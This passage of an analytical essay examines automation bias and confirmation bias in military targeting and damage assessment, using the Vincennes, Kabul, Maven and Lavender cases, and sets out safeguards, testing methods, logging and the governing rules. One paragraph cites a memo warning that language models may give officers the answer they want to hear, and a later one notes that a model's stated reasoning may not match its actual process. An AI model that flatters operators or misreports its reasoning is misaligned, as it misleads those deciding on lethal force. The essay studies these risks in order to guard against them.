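The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the errors were decisive. Even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have been "unidentified assumed hostile". It was also not answering warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide.

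Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, offers a rival explanation for the false altitude, in which Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. In this account, when the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines the same possibility. The 1988 report doesn't adopt this explanation, but its timeline offers some support. One to two minutes before the order to fire, an operator on the *Vincennes* briefly selected track 4474, which was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. That is much closer to the crew's figure of 445 knots than the airliner's real speed was. If Cox is right, the system's design was partly responsible for the error.

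Either way, algorithm aversion is not quite the right name for the error, because nobody looked at the radar data and decided that it was wrong. The crew relied on one another's spoken reports, partly because the large screens in front of the captain couldn't show altitude. The same could happen in damage assessment if an officer announces that a target is destroyed while the software correctly lists it as UNKNOWN.

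The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* may have trusted Aegis too much. He judged from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner. Cox writes that he didn't pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had a better picture.

### Kabul and the second explosion

In the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, staff misjudged the target before the strike and again when they assessed what the missile had hit. Three days earlier, a suicide attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours because intelligence had warned of an attack with such a car and this one had stopped near a suspected Islamic State compound. At 4:53 p.m. a drone fired a Hellfire missile at the car in a courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

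U.S. Central Command (2021) announced the same day that "significant secondary explosions" indicated a substantial amount of explosive material in the car. On 1 September General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called the strike "righteous" and cited the secondary explosions, according to Good Morning America. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted the strike had been a mistake. He said the most likely cause of the fireball was a propane tank behind the car, according to the transcript from U.S. Central Command (2021).

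The analysts correctly observed that the fireball was much larger than a Hellfire would normally cause, but they explained it wrongly. The fireball was weak evidence that the car was a bomb, and it looked strong mainly to people who already believed that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car full of explosives produces such a fireball 90 percent of the time, and a strike in a courtyard with fuel or cooking gas does so 30 percent of the time. The fireball is then three times as likely if the car was a bomb. A staff that was already 80 percent sure of a bomb would become 92 percent sure, while one that started at 10 percent would reach only 25 percent.

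This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. In the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, named it as a cause, along with "execution errors" and poor communication. He found no violation of law. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that the operators missed a child who was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. Said added that the child was not "100 percent obvious" even to people who watched the footage later without time pressure.

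Time pressure explains only part of the error. McKenzie said that the team had no time to study the driver's habits, but also that "this was not a rushed strike". Over eight hours, the team had many chances to notice that the driver's day looked ordinary. One of the stops was the office of an aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International. But as the team kept watching, it interpreted more and more of what it saw as signs of an attack, including the bags and jugs that the men carried.

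Automation bias is a poor explanation because the public findings don't mention any software that chose the car or interpreted the fireball. People watched the video and drew the wrong conclusion themselves.

### What a trained model would have added

Software could have made the Kabul error harder to correct. A model might be trained on videos of earlier strikes, with labels taken from the strike teams' own reports. If those teams usually wrote "explosives present" after a large fireball, and nobody inspected most of the sites, the model would learn to give that label to large fireballs, including one from a propane tank.

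The staff might then count the label as a second piece of evidence. If they believed that the model reported explosives in 90 percent of cars that carried them and 10 percent of cars that didn't, they would multiply their odds by nine, and their confidence would rise from 92 percent to more than 99. But the model has only detected the fireball, which the staff had already taken into account, so the figure should stay at 92 percent. If the staff then filed the strike as another confirmed car bomb, their mistake would enter the training data for the next version of the model.

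Software helps a staff most when its output can reveal errors in their assessment. A model that searched for something else, such as every moving person in the courtyard, might have drawn attention to the child, although a partly hidden figure is hard for software to detect too.

### Looking for civilian harm after a strike

US doctrine requires a collateral damage assessment even when planners predicted no civilian harm. The Kabul strike shows why this is needed, because the strike team believed that the courtyard held only two men. A rule requiring an assessment only when planners predicted civilian harm would not have applied.

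The first announcement reported "no indications at this time" of civilian casualties. How informative that was depended on how well anyone had been able to look for them, and American troops were confined to the airport and couldn't visit the house.

Common Dreams, citing documents that the New York Times obtained, reports that some analysts raised the possibility of civilian deaths within minutes and had concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) says that the military knew of civilian casualties by 2 a.m. the next day, but that the Pentagon didn't officially acknowledge the deaths until mid-September. The failure was therefore partly in how the analysts' findings were handled.

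The wrong explanation of the fireball also distorted the assessment of civilian harm. In an update on the day of the strike, U.S. Central Command (2021) acknowledged reports of casualties but suggested that explosives in the car might have caused some of them. The supposed bomb was therefore used both to justify the strike and to explain the deaths. People who did not take part in the strike should probably assess civilian harm, using information from hospitals, relatives and journalists as well as the original video.

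Damage software can't assess harm to people on its own. A model that labels buildings has no category for the people inside them, and someone in a house labelled "undamaged" may still have been hurt by flying glass.

### Early use of Maven in Syria and Somalia

Maven's image-recognition software had been in use for years before the war with Iran. In October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, it detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi. Two men died, and a third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

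As far as anyone knows, the software correctly detected a vehicle. That didn't establish whether the passengers were a threat, and the public account doesn't say how the commander judged this. If he treated the alert itself as a sign of danger, that was automation bias, but if he would have attacked any vehicle so close to the raid, the rules for the operation are the better explanation.

Shabibi's investigation for Airwars, which The Intercept published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, also covers Somalia. Maven arrived at the country's Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased after the software was introduced.

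The increase is a fair challenge to supporters who say Maven made strikes safer and more accurate, but it doesn't show that Maven was the cause. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted remains classified, so outsiders can compare the periods before and after its arrival but not strikes with and without it. Other things also changed in the same period. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, as the New York Times reported at the time, and the number of strikes rose sharply.

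More strikes can raise the death toll even if the average strike kills fewer civilians. Suppose 15 strikes killed six civilians in the year before a new system, and 45 strikes killed 12 in the year after. Deaths doubled, but deaths per strike fell from 0.40 to 0.27. That fall wouldn't prove that the system helped, since commanders might have shifted strikes from towns to remote camps. Comparing Somalia with a similar campaign that had the same change of rules but no Maven would be more informative, as would comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months. The military has the records for the second comparison.

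The strike on the school in Minab does not yet provide evidence about automation bias, because no published official finding establishes that AI had a role in it.

### Lavender and the dispute over human review

Accounts of Lavender, an Israeli intelligence system, conflict on how carefully people checked its output. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found about 90 percent of them correct, and then approved wide use of the list. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

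The Israeli military denied this in a statement that the Guardian published. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and military orders.

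The two accounts may partly describe different things, since a written rule can require an independent examination while a unit under pressure does a much quicker check. Logs of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected could settle the question, but they are not public.

The answer also determines what kind of failure this was. Automation bias is a good explanation if orders required a thorough examination and officers skipped it because they trusted the list. But if commanders had accepted the error rate and wanted only a quick check, the officers were using the system as intended. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who shouldn't have been on it, and checking that each person was male would have missed most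 of them.

### Orders, time limits and accepted error rates

One way to separate an operator's bias from the organisation's choices is to ask whether a careful person with the same orders and information would have avoided the harm:

| Incident | Orders and limits | Would a careful operator have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute to decide; permission to fire in self-defence; training to trust the system | Perhaps, by waiting, at the risk of being hit by a real missile |
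| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Under five minutes; a duty to defend the ship against a possible attacker | Perhaps; the console showed the aircraft climbing, but Crowe doubted that this would have settled the matter |
| Kabul, 2021 | A self-defence standard of "reasonable certainty"; no long study of the target | Perhaps; there were eight hours in which to question the theory |
| Lavender, as the officers describe it | About 20 seconds per name; a known error rate of about 10 percent | In most cases no |

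The officers' account of Lavender is the clearest example of harm that doesn't depend on operator bias. They told Abraham that for each junior militant, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. At 20 civilians per strike, 100 strikes on junior militants could kill 2,000 civilians without any mistake by the software or its users. The Israeli military says it weighs each strike individually. But if the officers are right, more careful analysts would have done little to reduce this harm.

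Limits like these could also affect damage assessment. Suppose ten analysts have eight hours to check the software's labels for 1,000 struck sites. They have less than five minutes per site, but a modest check would take twenty. An investigator who later finds that the analysts accepted nearly every label might conclude that they trusted the software too much, even if they lacked the time to request another image. If the same analysts caught many more errors with twenty minutes per site, the schedule would be the main problem. If they still accepted nearly every label, automation bias would be more likely.

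The two causes can also reinforce each other. In the Patriot case, Army training produced the excessive trust that investigators later found in the crews.

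## Guarding against automation bias and testing the safeguards

A headquarters can influence how analysts use software by changing what they see, in what order, and how much time they have. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on medical staff and volunteers in simulations. Some made people follow the machine less often even when it was right, but a commander wants analysts to reject only its errors. No one seems to have published a test of these changes with damage images, so a headquarters that adopts a change should test it on its own analysts.

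| Choice | Who has tried it in experiments | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a human judgement before showing the label | Veterinary radiologists, online volunteers | Up to a few minutes per site | First judgements take seconds |
| Show the source image and the doubt beside the label | Online volunteers | Reading time | Analysts approve labels without opening the image |
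| Require independent confirmation | Two-person crews in a flight simulation | A second analyst or sensor | The second reader almost never disagrees |
| Assign a team to argue the opposite | Discussion groups | Experienced people | Its objections never lead to a new image or a changed finding |
| Train on known errors | Volunteers in simulations | Time off the job, repeated after software updates | Trainees catch the rehearsed errors but no others |
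| Allow UNKNOWN without penalty | Apparently nobody, directly | More open cases | UNKNOWN is never used, or surges at the end of a shift |

### Judging the image before seeing the label

An analyst who writes "roof intact, no sign of fire" before seeing a "destroyed" label can check the label against those notes. An analyst who sees the label first may look only for evidence that supports it, such as soot.

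In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine animal X-rays with an AI tool, and tested the effect of recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Radiologists who had to do this were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so the rule made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The rule didn't lengthen the task, which is a good reason to try it.

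*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways to make online volunteers think before accepting an AI's advice about healthier meals, such as having them answer first or wait for the advice. These volunteers over-relied on the AI less often than others who were simply shown its advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a headquarters should expect staff to complain about such safeguards and look for shortcuts.

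The West Point study can't show whether this order protects anyone, because Kahn and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first.

### Images, doubt and explanations

Unlike the source image, the program's explanation of its label is not independent evidence, because whatever led to a wrong label may also shape the explanation. One common type of explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the label. If the program labels an intact building "destroyed", the heat map might highlight a dark patch on the roof that looks like damage but is actually a shadow.

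Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations of an AI's answers can increase misplaced trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people used an AI's help to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the combined performance of person and AI.

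Showing the program's confidence is more promising, but only if the score is calibrated. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model that predicted incomes. The participants' decisions didn't improve, however, perhaps because they knew too little to do better when the model was unsure. An analyst with a blurred image would be in the same position, and would need a clearer image more than an improved confidence score.

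Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the research institute IAPS, that language models may also give operators the answer they want to hear. An officer who asks "Can we confirm that the hangar is destroyed?" might get a more favourable summary than one who asks what the images show. Staff can check for this by asking the model both questions about the same file.

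### Second opinions and organised dissent

Adding a second reader may not protect against automation bias. In the flight simulation reported in *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the computer didn't flag, and to follow its wrong instructions when other instruments contradicted them.

For high-stakes findings, confirmation should come from a different kind of source, such as radio intercepts, and the second analyst shouldn't know the first one's answer. This is practical if the staff is selective. Spending an extra 20 minutes on each of 50 targets that could endanger a landing would take about 17 hours of analysts' time.

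A team that argues the opposite looks for an innocent or unwelcome explanation for the same evidence. In Kabul, such a team could have asked what an aid worker's day would look like and compared it with the eight hours of video. The team should have real doubts about the finding. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that people in group discussions produced more and better ideas when somebody truly disagreed than when somebody played devil's advocate. A commander would do better to ask who on the staff doubts the finding than to pick an officer by rota.

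Software might help here too. Probasco and colleagues describe REASON, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, which is meant to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. But software that challenges an assessment should not run on the same model as the software that wrote it.

### Training on known errors

Patriot crews had never learned how their software failed, and experiments suggest that training on this would have helped somewhat. In the crew study, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), some of the 24 participants experienced failures of a diagnostic aid during training. They later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, but still not completely.

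For damage software, the course should use examples of the program's own errors, such as destroyed buildings it missed in intact streets, soot it labelled as collapse, and new roofs it labelled as undamaged. CSET recommends examinations and formal qualifications for operators involved in lethal operations. The examination should include some correct labels that look wrong, or trainees will learn to pass by rejecting every label.

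### Making UNKNOWN an acceptable answer

If a staff treats UNKNOWN as unfinished work, an analyst has good reason to guess. A scoring rule for exercises can correct this. Suppose a correct finding earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and UNKNOWN scores zero. An analyst whose chance of being right is p can expect to score p − 9(1 − p) by giving a finding, which is positive only if p is above 90 percent. If a wrong finding loses only one point, the expected score is positive whenever p is above 50 percent.

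The commander can set the penalty according to the stakes. But an analyst with a long queue might enter UNKNOWN just to shorten the queue, so each UNKNOWN entry should name the next step, such as "radar image requested for 14:00".

### Spending 14 minutes per target

Suppose forces strike 1,000 targets a day, and a headquarters has 20 analysts in two 12-hour shifts of ten. If meals, briefings and handovers take two hours of each shift, the analysts have 200 hours a day for assessment, or 12 minutes per target. A modest check takes 20 minutes, so they can check at most 600 targets a day.

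If the analysts gave each of the 1,000 sites 12 minutes, every check would be inadequate. Instead, they could spend two minutes sorting each site, which would use 2,000 of their 12,000 minutes, and do 500 full checks in the remaining time.

They should choose the sites where a check is most likely to change a decision. As before, C is the cost of a second strike, L is the loss from leaving a working target alone, and p is the chance that the target has already been destroyed. If the staff would otherwise strike again, a certain answer saves p × C on average, because it prevents wasted strikes. If the staff would otherwise stop, a certain answer saves (1 − p) × (L − C), because it reveals the survivors. The staff then multiplies the saving by the chance that a check would settle the question. In this illustration, C is 1 and a second strike always works:

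| Site | p | L | Decision without a check | Saving from a certain answer | Chance that a check settles it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher with conflicting reports | 80% | 5 | Evenly balanced | 0.80 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Launcher reported destroyed | 93% | 5 | Stop | 0.28 | 50% | 0.14 |
| Bunker reported destroyed | 66% | 5 | Strike again | 0.66 | 5% | 0.03 |
| Nearly empty store reported destroyed | 93% | 1.2 | Stop | 0.01 | 50% | Under 0.01 |

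The launcher with conflicting reports comes first because its probability is exactly at the threshold between stopping and striking again. The bunker ranks lower than its importance suggests because studying a picture of intact concrete for another 20 minutes will rarely resolve the uncertainty. The bunker needs another sensor, and the store doesn't need to be checked.

The table counts only strikes, so any sign of civilian harm should move a site to the front of the queue regardless of its score.

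Sorting has a serious weakness because p comes partly from the software. If the program labels a whole type of target wrongly but with high confidence, those sites will never reach an analyst. The staff should reserve some checks, perhaps 50 of the 500, for sites chosen at random from those it would otherwise skip. If 4 percent of the skipped labels are wrong, 50 checks will find an average of two errors a day, with a 13 percent chance of finding none on a given day. A week of these checks should find about 14 errors, enough to show whether they have something in common.

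### Testing analysts and software together

A vendor's accuracy figures describe the software alone, but the commander receives assessments that software and analysts produce together. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision.

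A test therefore has to compare analysts alone, software alone and both together on the same sites. The actual damage at those sites must be known, for example because they are on a bombing range or because inspectors visited them after earlier strikes. Each analyst judges half the sites with the software and half without it, and other analysts do the reverse, so each site is judged both ways but no analyst sees it twice.

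The testers also insert wrong outputs, which should resemble the software's real mistakes and be about as rare. If a fifth of the labels are absurd, analysts will become suspicious and the test won't measure how they behave at work. But the rarer the wrong labels, the larger the test must be. Estimating how often analysts follow wrong labels, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, takes about 100 trials with such labels. If 5 percent of labels are wrong, the test needs 2,000 trials, or 100 sites for each of 20 analysts. At 14.4 minutes per site, each analyst would need two full 12-hour shifts. The true margin of error is somewhat wider, because several trials come from the same person.

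Three measures matter most, and each needs the right denominator:

- Wrong advice followed: of the cases in which the analyst was right at first and the label was wrong, the share that end with the wrong answer.
- Right advice rejected: of the cases in which the analyst was wrong at first and the label was right, the share that still end with the wrong answer.
- Missed alerts: of the sites where the software should have raised an alert but didn't, the share in which the analyst also fails to act.

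The first two require a record of what each analyst judged before seeing the machine's label. If analysts normally see the label first, testers can only compare their error rates with those of analysts who work without it.

A hypothetical example shows why overall accuracy is not enough. Analysts and software each classify the same 1,000 sites as "destroyed" or "not destroyed". Working alone, the analysts get 800 right and the software gets 900 right, and their errors are independent.

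| | Before a new safeguard | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst and label both right | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong first answers that a right label corrects | 160 of 180 | 135 of 180 |
| Right first answers that survive a wrong label | 24 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Final answers that are right | 904 | 903 |

Before the safeguard, the analysts follow wrong advice 70 percent of the time and get only four more findings right than the software does alone. Afterwards they follow wrong advice 40 percent of the time, but they also reject right advice 25 percent of the time instead of 11, so the total number of correct findings hardly changes. The safeguard has only made them more sceptical, much as answering first did for the radiologists. It could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are the more dangerous ones, such as working launchers listed as destroyed.

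The staff should repeat the test with five minutes per site, and again with images from a region and season new to the software. Damage classifiers often do much worse on new events, and Probasco and colleagues recommend telling users where a system performs badly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add deliberate deception, such as false sensor data, to these concerns. They also fear that analysts who defer to the software for long enough will lose the skill to work alone, which is a good reason to repeat the analysts-alone part every few months.

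Inserted errors can only test for failures that somebody has thought of. In its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study it commissioned, the International Committee of the Red Cross notes that machine learning can fail in ways testers cannot anticipate. The test should therefore keep the software's real errors alongside the inserted ones.

Airports test screeners during real work by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then telling them at once that the images were fake. A headquarters could test analysts the same way with false damage assessments, but a false "not destroyed" that went beyond the analyst's screen could cause a real attack. It is safer to run the test on a copy of the system that is cut off from live target lists.

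### Logs that can catch an error later

A staff can learn from real strikes only if it keeps the original assessment. Databases often overwrite an entry when better information arrives, which leaves the target list correct but destroys the evidence that anyone was wrong. For each site, the log should keep:

- the images used, when the sensor took them, and whether the analyst opened them;
- the software version, its label, its score and the threshold in force;
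- the analyst's first and final judgements, with the time of each and the reason for any change;
- the wording that reached the commander, and the decision;
- any later ground truth, with its source and date, and the reason somebody checked that site.

The version matters because a supplier may replace the model during a war, as happened with Maven. The date matters because an inspector who arrives two months later may find a repaired building or an empty field.

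The reason for checking a site is easy to forget, but without it the error rates can be badly wrong. Take the 1,000 strikes from the earlier examples. The classifier reported 725 targets as destroyed, of which 50 had survived, and 275 as not destroyed, of which 75 had been destroyed. Suppose the staff later establishes the truth for 80 percent of the "not destroyed" sites, because crews return to them, but for only 20 percent of the "destroyed" ones:

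| | Reported destroyed and checked | Reported not destroyed and checked | Share reported destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually destroyed | 135 | 60 | 69% (true rate 90%) |
| Actually survived | 10 | 160 | 6% (true rate 20%) |

The log would make the software look poor at recognising destruction but very good at avoiding false "destroyed" reports. If the staff chooses which sites to check at random, it knows the chance of checking each kind of site and can correct for this by counting each checked "destroyed" site five times and each checked "not destroyed" site 1.25 times.

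People will write honest first judgements only if the log isn't mainly used to punish them. CSET suggests treating errors like aircraft mishaps, with a "responsible AI officer" in each unit who records both system flaws and user mistakes and reports them upwards.

### Which rules cover decision support

Few rules written for military AI bind the software discussed here:

| Rule | Binding? | Does it cover decision support? |
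|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Yes | Through the people who use it |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | No | Yes |
| UN experts' text on autonomous weapons (2026) | No | Only if the system can also attack by itself |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Pentagon | No |
| 2024 US notice on civilian harm in combat assessment | On US staffs | At most indirectly |

The laws of war provide the strongest basis for guarding against automation bias. According to the ICRC, commanders must assess the available information before an attack, and relying on a single system's output to decide that an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy that duty. A second strike is also an attack, so the same reasoning applies when a system recommends one. But the law doesn't specify how many sources commanders must compare or how long they must spend on the assessment.

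The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, comes closest to addressing the subject. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limitations and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This covers an analyst using a damage classifier, but it is only a recommendation, and a state could meet it with as little as an hour-long slide presentation.

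Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, generates targets or ranks options. They want the Pentagon to extend it. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 may fill part of the gap by providing for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework could still miss errors that arise when tired people use the models.

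The 2024 notice covers how staffs assess civilian harm, not how developers build software, so it would affect a decision support system only through the staff using it. The organisation behind this work has also become less secure. In March 2025, CERL (2025), a centre for ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania, cited press reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was moving to close the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Center of Excellence's annual report for 2025, from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called, describes a workshop for intelligence, operations and planning staff. This suggests the Center was still doing some work after the press reports, though a workshop is not a way of checking staff's assessments.

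### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a clause that states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also called for realistic simulations and for training in the systems' limitations. The May 2025 version used the wording "detect, correct or mitigate". The newer wording drops detection, although it sounds stronger, and a state can't know whether it has prevented the bias unless it checks for it.

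Delegates argued over these clauses until the last week. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should" because it regards reducing bias as a precaution the law already requires. Australia wanted simulations to be "realistic", while Britain wanted them only "when necessary". Britain also said "traceable" meant being able to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, which is roughly what a good audit log provides.

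The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By then they had removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The month before, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called those requirements essential in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Human Rights Watch doesn't list the automation-bias clause among the cuts, which suggests but doesn't prove that it survived.

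Even the strongest version would not have covered most damage assessment. The December draft covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. That excludes a program that labels hangars but would include a drone that judged the damage from its own attack and then struck again unaided. Calling such a drone "decision support" wouldn't exempt it, because the chair stated that a system's capabilities count, not the purpose it was designed for (United Nations transcript).

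In November the member states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. Headquarters that want safeguards for damage software before 2028 will probably have to write their own.

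### Three sets of recommendations

CSET, IAPS and ICRC all want users to understand what their software can't do, but they ask different people to act. CSET advises commanders to decide when, where and for what a system may be used, and to recertify units regularly. Under such a rule, a commander might accept labels for open runways in clear weather but not for bunkers. A team test with inserted errors would give recertification a concrete measure.

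Writing for IAPS, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make a named person accountable for each engagement, conduct legal reviews of the software, and keep readable records of a model's reasoning. They also want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. Naming an accountable person would take little effort, but the operator reviews may not be feasible. If 14.4 minutes had to cover all six phases, each would get less than two and a half minutes. The reasoning records would be useful to investigators, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. Given the experiments on explanations, the records may be more useful in the log than displayed next to the label.

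The ICRC is most concerned that users have the information and time to challenge an output, compare it with another source and deliberate before acting. This fits the evidence that people defer to a machine most when they can't check its output. But with ten usable hours per shift, spending 20 minutes checking each of the 1,000 targets would take 34 analysts instead of 20. Without the extra analysts, the headquarters would have to strike fewer targets or leave some labels unchecked.

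### When a check costs more than it saves

Officers who resist added checks have a serious argument. A surviving launcher can move or fire while analysts deliberate, and the deaths it causes matter as much as those from a hasty strike. Faster assessment can also save lives, for instance when it leads commanders to cancel a second attack on a building where rescuers have arrived.

The launcher with conflicting reports has a 20 percent chance of still working and would do five strikes' worth of harm if left alone. If a working launcher has a 10 percent chance of leaving each hour, an hour's delay adds an expected loss of about 0.2 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.10 strikes. A check that saves 0.40 strikes on average is therefore worth a delay of up to roughly four hours. The 20 minutes of analysis adds a loss of only about 0.03. Most of the risk comes from time spent in the queue, so a staff that needs speed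 should move urgent cases to the front before it shortens the checks.

Some checks also make results worse. If software recognises cut runways better than analysts do, reviewing every such label wastes hours and introduces mistakes. If tests prove this, a headquarters could reasonably check only a random sample of those labels and spend the time saved on targets where analysts have evidence that the software lacks.

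The ICRC accepts that faster decisions can be a military benefit, but it notes that the US Army's own guidance on preventing civilian casualties recommends "tactical patience", which means slowing down when the situation allows. The time available depends on the target. A collapsed bridge won't move, so a staff that assesses it as urgently as a mobile launcher loses time for checking without gaining anything.
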